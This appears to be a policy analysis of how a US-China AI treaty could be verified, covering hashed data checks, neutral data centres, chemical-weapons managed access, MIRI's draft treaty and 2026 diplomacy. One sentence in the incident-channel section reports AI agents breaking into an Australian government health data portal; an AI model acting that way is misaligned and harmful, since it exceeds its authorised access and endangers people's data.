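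The most capable country has the most to lose from leaks. Suppose Norvia's best laboratory is a year ahead of Teska's, and inspections leak training methods from both. Teska could save up to a year of work, while Norvia would learn little. Norvia would also receive more inspections, because it has more chips. If the agreement allowed frontier development, Teska could use the leaked methods at once. Under a halt, it could not use them openly, but they would shorten its breakout time if the halt collapsed.

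The harm an inspection does depends on how much it adds to what rivals already know. Showing inspectors a secret that intelligence agencies have already stolen does little further damage. Harack and colleagues say that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. Spies may therefore already be able to get some of the secrets that companies want to keep from inspectors.

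### Checking data without reading it

Like the network-tap design, a system that Harack and colleagues propose would use hashes to check data without showing them to the inspecting country. Suppose Teska suspects that a Norvian developer trained a model on prohibited biological data. The check would work like this:

1. Before the run, engineers from both countries examine the data centre and confirm that data can enter or leave only through monitored connections.
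2. During the run, the system sends Teska hashes of the data. The developer first mixes a long random number into each file, or Teska could hash its own guesses and look for a match.
3. Teska challenges one week of the run. The developer encrypts that week's data and sends them to a neutral data centre that both countries have inspected and continue to monitor.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes and then run Teska's tests. Both countries have reviewed the software, but Teska keeps the test questions secret so that the developer can't train a model to pass them.
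5. The system releases only an agreed answer, such as "complies" or "does not comply", and deletes the data.

The developer never has to open data that nobody challenges. The two countries could also agree to let the developer wait months before opening any data. This would suit military work that becomes less sensitive with time, but it would be too slow for a halt.

The neutral data centre would be a larger or better-protected version of the trusted clusters that inspectors need to re-run work. Harack and colleagues would put it in a third country and let nothing in or out without both sides' consent. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory, in case someone attacked the building.

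Software will sometimes give an unclear answer, and a person may then have to examine the data. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. In the neutral data centre, an assessor could see only the data the host had agreed to show, and would report only whether that data complied. Afterwards, the assessor might be barred for several years from working for any government or leading AI company. Harack and colleagues also consider isolating assessors for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

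### Trusting the instruments

The host will worry that an inspector's device secretly copies its data, and inspectors will worry that a device from the host sends false reports. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Harack and colleagues favour simple devices that the two countries could make together on older production lines.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that needs no processor trusted by both sides. It uses optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre-optic cable without electronics, and generates random numbers by *coin-flip protocols*. In a typical protocol, Teska picks a number and sends Norvia a hash of it. Norvia then announces its own number, and Teska reveals the first one. The sum of the two numbers decides the result, so neither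 country can steer it.

Limits on what a device can send out protect the host if the device is rigged. Suppose a device may send one 256-bit hash a second. If it sent stolen data disguised as hashes, it would need about 59 years to transmit a 60-gigabyte model, the size of gpt-oss-120B, but only 16 minutes to transmit ten pages of notes on a training method. A rate limit therefore protects weights much better than methods, so the host should also calculate each hash itself and block any that differ.

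Power meters need limits too. Harack and colleagues warn that measuring a chip's power use about 1,000 times a second could reveal the data it is processing, whereas totals for a whole site could not. But inspectors would learn less from these totals about what the chips were doing.

Inspectors also have reason to restrict outgoing data, because a host could otherwise smuggle out the results of undeclared work. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a three-week desk study, estimates that guarded sites could reduce such leaks to a very low rate for less than 1% of the cluster's cost.

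### What exists so far

Most of these parts exist separately, but nobody has assembled them into a working system:

| Protection | Progress |
|---|---|
| Hashes of files | In everyday use |
| Secure processing inside AI chips | On sale, but unproven for large training runs |
| Power readings that identify the type of work | Early recordings from real chips |
| A gateway that hashes all of a site's traffic | Design |
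| Defences against smuggled data | Desk study |
| Neutral data centre | Proposal |

Nvidia's H100 already has *confidential computing*, which processes data in a secure area hidden from the machine's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less optimistic than Harack and colleagues about how soon inspectors could rely on this feature. It finds the feature better suited to checking one chip than a whole frontier training run, because support for many chips working together is not ready. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the start-up Lucid Computing is building software that uses such secure areas to give yes-or-no answers about a chip's work, while Amodo Design is developing a way to re-run parts of that work.

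Researchers are now working on sensors in the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electrical current in Nvidia H200 chips during training, ordinary model use and non-AI work. Some recordings include training hidden within declared use, a kind of cheating that inspectors would need to recognise.

The neutral data centre is the largest gap. Harack and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that its main technical obstacles were security problems with no publicly known solution. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly addresses these problems with a design for sites that run finished models behind one-way data links and are meant to resist the most advanced state attackers. RAND says such a site could be built today with proven technology, though it still recommends prototypes. But the design protects one owner from outsiders,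 while a neutral data centre would have to protect two rivals from each other even though engineers from both had access to the building.

Harack and colleagues thought a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years. David (in Somerville) still found the tools unready in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026). David is a self-described non-expert, but the judgement fits the state of the individual components.

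### Managed access at chemical plants

While these tools are unavailable, a treaty could let the host cover or close off items unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to be as unintrusive as their task allows. A host can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors must consider its proposals for protecting them. The annex containing these rules is as legally binding as the main text, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The treaty also calls for each country to accept every inspector by name, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

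For challenge inspections, the treaty has a fuller procedure called *managed access*. A host may shroud equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a sample of buildings, which the inspectors choose. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

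Some of this would transfer easily to AI. During a chip count, a data centre could cover its screens, close off unrelated offices and let inspectors choose which servers to open. The restriction on chemical analysis resembles the yes-or-no answer from a neutral data centre. But logging off the computers would remove most of the evidence in an AI inspection. Inspectors can test a chemical sample without learning how the plant makes its products, whereas an AI developer's training code may be both its most valuable secret and the proof of what it did. Managed access therefore works well for visits at level 4 but poorly for the closer checks at levels 5 and 6.

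### Should military sites get lighter inspections?

Article VII, paragraph 5, of MIRI's draft treaty requires the treaty's technical body to vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. More sensitive sites might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits.

Scher and colleagues would treat some data centres differently because some would be more useful than others for forbidden training, and because militaries and intelligence agencies may refuse any monitoring of theirs. Some of those military and intelligence centres could exceed the 16-chip threshold while doing work unrelated to AI, but the technical body would still have to establish that they were not doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different treatment could weaken the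 agreement if countries saw it as unfair.

A bigger problem than unfairness is that the paragraph reduces physical access at sensitive sites, where a government could most easily hide a violation because secrecy is normal and the staff are used to keeping secrets. The paragraph also does not define a sensitive site, so a government could try to claim the label for a cluster it wanted to protect.

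The paragraph also relies on remote monitoring, which Scher and colleagues themselves think owners could probably bypass today. Paragraph 3 of the same article requires a shutdown whenever the available methods can't give enough assurance. Together, the two paragraphs could force a military to choose between admitting foreign inspectors and switching off its AI chips until automated checks work.

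Drafters could write a better exception by capping the total computing capacity of all the sites a country lists as sensitive, which would limit what its government could do with the exception. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 3,200 H100s would need a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a cap of 3,200 H100s could work in an agreement that uses California's threshold. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the equivalent cap would be 32 chips, too few to be much use to a military.

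Governments could also keep military computing and large-scale AI training in separate buildings. In its draft, MIRI already asks countries to avoid putting AI chips alongside unrelated computers, and Harack and colleagues advise governments not to build AI facilities next to sensitive equipment. Where the two can't be separated, the treaty could borrow the rule from the chemical weapons treaty that a host restricting access must offer other evidence.

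### Rules that governments could verify without exposing secrets

Harack and colleagues compare several kinds of agreement, assuming that militaries will use AI for secret work:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
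| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling resources is the easiest case because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses their contributions. For rules on data-centre computation, exposure can be limited only if someone builds the system of hashes and neutral checks.

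Weapons and other mobile devices are much harder to inspect. An enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures, and information about its location could help the enemy destroy it. Even if inspectors approved the model in a drone, its owner could install a different one after they left. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this with a model's weights, which give no such outward sign of how the model will behave.

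A weapon could instead keep sealed logs for a neutral body to examine later, perhaps years after a conflict. This would need no speculative technology, but it would require software that could judge compliance with the laws of war without showing the logs to foreign officials. Harack and colleagues expect that to be extremely difficult.

For military computing that falls between a data centre and a weapon, Harack and colleagues suggest putting AI chips in shipping containers, an idea they call highly speculative. Both countries would inspect a container at a joint facility, and its owner could then move it to a secret location. Sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody had tampered with the chips. If the reports stopped, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection. Many repairs would also require bringing it back, and the sensor data might reveal its location.

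A treaty that scales inspections to computing capacity can leave out most individual weapons, since the computer in a drone is far below even MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. This matters little if the aim is to control the training of frontier models, which needs large clusters, but it would be a serious omission in an agreement about how militaries use AI.

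## Would the United States and China accept the heaviest inspections?

Better protection for secrets would make inspections easier to accept, but nobody could force the United States or China to accept them. A capacity rule would also put most of the burden on these two countries. If inspectors divided 100 yearly visits between them by their shares of recent AI compute (72% and about 10% of the world total), the United States would get 88 and China 12.

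An American president would then have to persuade Congress to admit foreign inspectors, some of them Chinese, seven times as often as China did. Equal numbers of inspections would be easier to defend at home. But if each country got 50 visits, inspectors would spend seven times as much effort on each Chinese chip as on each American one, and inspections would no longer be proportional to computing capacity.

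### What each government would gain and lose

Both governments would gain assurance that the other wasn't secretly ahead. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials expect even talks to give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. American inspectors with access to chip registers and job logs in China would learn far more, but so would Chinese inspectors in the United States.

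The two governments could also restrain everyone else. Scher and colleagues think a halt by the United States and China alone would probably last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. Their draft treaty presumes members will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. The United States and China would jointly run the agreement, so they would decide most of the rules for other countries.

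Access to chips gives China a further reason to join. Under the draft, sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can now buy under licence is the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese firms renting chips in other countries. Membership could reverse much of the effect of these restrictions, although the United States could still block sales of chipmaking equipment, which need the agreement of both powers. Under a halt, China could use the extra chips only for permitted work, such as running existing models. A milder agreement would let China train frontier models on them, so the United States would be less willing to offer the chips.

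The United States' main reason to refuse is its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the country would give up that lead under their treaty. An agreement limited to safety tests would preserve it in principle, but inspectors might leak the methods behind it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in talks on AI, argues that staying ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, inspections that slowed American companies would make the country less safe even if China complied.

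China's reasons to refuse have more to do with concealment. Nobody outside the country knows how many chips it has, partly because smuggled chips leave no reliable record. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. An accurate register would show whether he is right. If China proved stronger than he thinks, Washington might tighten its export controls, and if it proved weaker, Beijing would lose bargaining power. A register would also give American prosecutors leads on smugglers, unless the treaty included an amnesty.

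Both militaries would object to foreigners near their computers. China's may object more strongly because the country has fewer chips and would lose a larger share of them if an enemy used the register to find and destroy a single site.

Mark Daley's essay in War on the Rocks gives three conditions under which a bargain might still be possible. Both sides would have to expect AI development to continue, and neither could expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. The burden of an emergency effort to catch up with a rival's secret advance would also have to outweigh the value of secrecy. The second condition is the hardest to meet. If American leaders believe that the first country to build a much more capable AI will dominate the others, they have little reason to warn China that one is coming.

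MIRI, by contrast, argues for a halt because it believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that accepted this would see little value in winning the race. But Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

### Three inspections or seven

A dispute about the number of inspections can really be about trust, as in the 1963 test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. According to Daley, neither number came from a technical calculation, and each reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept. The two sides also disagreed about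 inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so compromising on five inspections might not have produced an agreement.

The difference between three and seven visits could matter a lot in an AI treaty. Suppose intelligence agencies suspect 20 buildings, one of which contains a hidden cluster. Inspectors choosing at random have a 15% chance of entering the right one with three visits and a 35% chance with seven. By the usual deterrence calculation, three visits deter cheating only if the loss from being caught is more than 5.7 times the gain from cheating undetected, while seven visits lower that threshold to 1.9 times.

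Opponents of a test ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology, the construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents assumed it would be easy and argued that any chance of success made the treaty worthless. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same argument about a secret data centre powered by an aircraft carrier's reactor. Such a data centre is physically possible, but a treaty doesn't have to rule out every possible violation to be worth having.

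### What the Soviet Union and the United States later accepted

The Soviet position had changed by 1987, when the two countries agreed to 13 years of inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Each could inspect the other's listed sites 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The limits were the same for both, although the Soviet Union had about twice as many missiles to destroy. Inspectors also stayed permanently outside a missile factory in each country. They could weigh vehicles leaving the factory and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside the factory.

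START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, went further. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The two sides also exchanged nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. The closest equivalent for AI would be sharing workload records from large training runs.

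These treaties show that a government can reverse a long-standing refusal, but they are only partly comparable to an AI treaty. Their signatories had roughly equal nuclear forces, and each already knew the other could destroy it. Inspectors counted large objects whose existence was no secret. In AI, one country has about seven times the other's compute, and the evidence of compliance may include the most valuable secrets. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

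### American and Chinese conditions on inspection

The American record on chemical weapons is more relevant to private companies. The Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, including one that bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The 1998 law implementing the treaty requires a warrant if a plant's owner won't admit inspectors. It also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty has no such exception.

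Congress would probably want similar terms for AI. MIRI's draft already forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a site where developers are training a model. But a rule like the one on chemical samples could also prevent the use of the neutral data centre that some researchers propose, because developers would have to send encrypted training data to a third country. A presidential right of refusal would be more damaging, because if the United States claimed one, China would want one too, and each country could then close its most important sites to inspectors.

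China has accepted routine chemical inspections on a large scale and received its 500th industry visit in 2024, but it has been wary of inspections based on suspicion. When it ratified the chemical treaty in 1997, it declared that members must not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. In the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, it objected to inspections triggered by other countries' intelligence and wanted each inspection to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's council. The negotiators settled on 30 of the council's 51 members. China and the United States both signed that treaty, but neither has ratified it. China has never opened its nuclear forces to another country's inspectors.

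This record suggests that both governments would accept a formula more readily than state-level judgement. They have let inspectors into ordinary businesses under fixed rules but have resisted visits that begin with an accusation. They are therefore likely to accept routine inspections of declared clusters more readily than searches for hidden ones, although a halt depends heavily on those searches.

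### The two-member council in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft puts the United States and China in charge to win their support. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which appoints the head of the technical body, sets the budget and approves challenge inspections. Both must agree on these decisions, and each can veto what the technical body does. They also pay the regular costs. Other countries can join the council later only if both powers agree.

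The United States and China would also check each other directly. Each would run its own verification effort, built on its intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned, unfiltered. This would reassure a government that didn't trust an international agency. But every member's registers and inspection results would go to both Washington and Beijing, which other members might dislike.

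Because an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve medium-sized training runs, either government could hold up the other's permitted research during an unrelated quarrel, and the other could retaliate in the same way. A fixed deadline and a published list of valid objections would reduce this risk.

Taiwan is another difficulty, because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims the island as its own. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the agreement, which includes the United States, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites. China would have to tolerate a similar American role in a much more valuable industry.

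### Who could block a challenge inspection?

The draft lets members request a challenge inspection when there is credible information about dangerous AI activity. If the council approves, the host country must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host country and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors.

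The veto makes these rules much weaker against the two largest powers than against anyone else:

| Agreement | How a challenge inspection gets approval | Can the suspected country block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it | No |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | At least 30 of 51 council members vote for it | No |
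| MIRI's draft | The United States and China both agree | Only if it is the United States or China |

Under the draft, a country's power to refuse a challenge inspection depends on its political status rather than its computing capacity. The United States and China, which together hold about four-fifths of recent compute, could each veto an inspection of itself or of a friendly country. A small country with 1,000 chips would have to admit inspectors whenever the two powers agreed. Neither power could use its veto to keep inspectors out of its declared clusters, because the draft requires continuous verification there, but each could veto the methods that the technical body chose.

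A government that vetoed an inspection in the council wouldn't be breaking the treaty, because the duty to give access begins only when the council calls for an inspection.

A veto would still give the rival some information. Suppose American agencies think there is a 10% chance that a Chinese building hides a cluster. The effect of a veto depends on how often an innocent government would use one:

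| Chance that a guilty government vetoes | Chance that an innocent government vetoes | Chance of a hidden cluster after a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 67% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why protecting secrets matters. If innocent governments often have military reasons to refuse an inspection, a guilty one can refuse without drawing much suspicion. A refusal looks far more suspicious if inspectors can do their work without exposing much else. The rival could then respond outside the council, by imposing sanctions or leaving the treaty.

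### Twenty inspections a year

The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, though the council can change this limit if both members agree. The limit is the same for the United States as for a country with no AI chips. A small country might have only 40 customers that use enough electricity for a cluster of 10,000 chips, so inspectors could visit half of them in a year. If a large country had 4,000 such customers, inspectors could visit 0.5% of them.

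The limit should depend on the size of the search, perhaps measured by the number of large electricity users, rather than on declared capacity, because a hidden cluster doesn't appear in a declaration. Both the United States and China would then have high limits, and China's would be higher than its declared chips suggest.

Three inspections that the other side can't refuse would be more useful than 20 that it could block. Drafters could give each country five guaranteed inspections a year in the other's territory and still require the council's approval for any more. If a cluster were hidden in one of 20 suspected buildings, five inspections would have a 25% chance of finding it. The host could cover unrelated equipment, as it can under the chemical treaty. This arrangement might be enough for an agreement about safety tests, but it would be a weak basis for a halt, since three out of four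 hidden clusters would go undetected that year unless other evidence narrowed the search.

### Where the two governments stood in late 2026

Relations on AI improved during 2026, but neither government moved towards inspections. In May the two countries agreed to restart talks on AI safety. In September, American officials proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said at the time that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency".

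President Trump and President Xi then agreed in Washington on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and on a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November.

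Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, quickly set limits, saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An inspectorate with authority over American data centres is the sort of thing he meant to exclude.

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. After the meeting, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said they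 would create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military pledge. The pledge would be very hard to verify because an inspector can't tell from a weapon's software whether a person will approve its use in wartime.

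At the same summit Trump again opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. Such a ban would make it simpler to decide who is responsible for foreign-owned sites. It would also put more of the world's compute, and so more of the inspections, in the United States.

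US domestic politics may make an agreement harder to reach. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November's elections. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. A spying scandal at Nvidia that month has probably made Chinese inspectors less welcome.

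Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks the American lead is large enough to be worth protecting but small enough for China to believe it can catch up. These judgements fit what the two governments have said and done.

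### Incident reports are not inspections

A government can take part in an incident channel without letting anyone check what it says. Inspections take away much of its control over what the other side learns:

| Step | Who chooses what to reveal | Can the other side check it? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warning | The government sending it | Only if it can see the effects | Agreed in principle |
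| Exchange of testing methods | Each government | Partly, by trying the methods | Discussed |
| Reciprocal visit | The host | Partly | Not announced |
| Routine inspection | The treaty's rules | Yes | Not announced |
| Challenge inspection | The country with the suspicion | Yes, if it gets in | Not announced |

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats September's agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce misunderstanding, rather than as arms control. The agreement has no means of verification or enforcement and doesn't restrain either country's AI development.

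The channel could still be useful. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into a government health data portal in Australia. If agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was under deliberate attack, and a prompt explanation could prevent a crisis. But Beijing would not learn from the explanation how many chips the United States had or what it was training.

Even this limited step requires information that the governments don't reliably have. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Lee and Hedlin find in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires such reports. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September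 doesn't require them to report to regulators either.

The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more regulation, including mandatory safety tests, but divides the work among several ministries and has no specialist agency. Neither government is yet equipped to report fully on its own companies, let alone receive inspectors. A national reporting system would prepare each country for both tasks, and each could build one without any concession from the other.

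### Instruments, pilot sites and visits

If the two governments wanted to move towards inspections, one way to start would be to install instruments before admitting people. The INF treaty's factory monitoring is a useful model, because inspectors learned what came out of the gate without seeing how the factory worked. At a data centre, the equivalent would be cameras at the loading bay, a meter on the main power supply and a limit on traffic to other sites. These would help show whether chips had arrived or left and how heavily the site was being used, but they couldn't show what was being trained there.

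Instruments also have a disadvantage compared with inspectors, because their data can be stored until someone has better tools for analysing it. Daley warns that even simple totals, combined with satellite images and hiring records, could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments or how often its chips break down. He wants the inspected country to be able to check what the instruments collected, what the other side kept and who it shared the data with. A deadline for both sides to delete the raw data would help, although neither could be sure that the other had complied.

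Pilot sites would let the United States and China test their methods before they argued about a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent in 1988, when American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. The results helped the two governments agree on how to verify a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which they had signed in 1974 but didn't bring into force until 1990.

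The United States and China could each offer one commercial data centre for a joint test, with a few thousand older chips and no frontier models. Engineers from both sides would install meters and re-run sample jobs, and then each team would try to cheat at its own site while the other tried to catch it. The test would produce measured error rates, which neither side has now, while revealing few secrets. Opponents would also find it harder to claim that every imaginable trick was sure to work.

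Such work can take a long time. An international group of seismologists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley argues that this would be too slow for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Unofficial tests seem the most realistic option for now, since universities and companies could run them without either president having to endorse inspections.

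Reciprocal visits would be the easiest step to explain to the public, because each side would make and receive the same number. If hosts chose the sites, visitors would learn little about compliance, but officials would get used to visas, escorts and rules about what visitors may photograph. The number of visits each country receives could then gradually shift towards its share of compute. If there were 100 visits a year, half could be split equally and half by compute share. The United States would then receive 69 and China 31, instead of the 88 and 12 they would receive based on compute alone.

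National inspectors could do much of the daily work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, so American companies in sensitive industries are used to permanent government observers. If each government inspected its own data centres, foreign inspectors could check a sample of the results, and fewer foreigners would be on site. But a government that wanted to cheat would control most of the evidence, so the foreign inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves.

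The best order for introducing inspections depends on the agreement. For safety tests, the two countries could begin with national reporting and a pilot site, then allow each other the same small number of visits, and finally accept inspections that neither could refuse. That might take several years, but the arrangement would be useful at each stage. A halt would have to move faster, because it would need inspectors in the largest data centres from the first day and a way to search for hidden ones soon afterwards. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building measures. The hardest stage would be when both governments gave up the right to keep inspectors out, which MIRI's draft doesn't require for undeclared sites.
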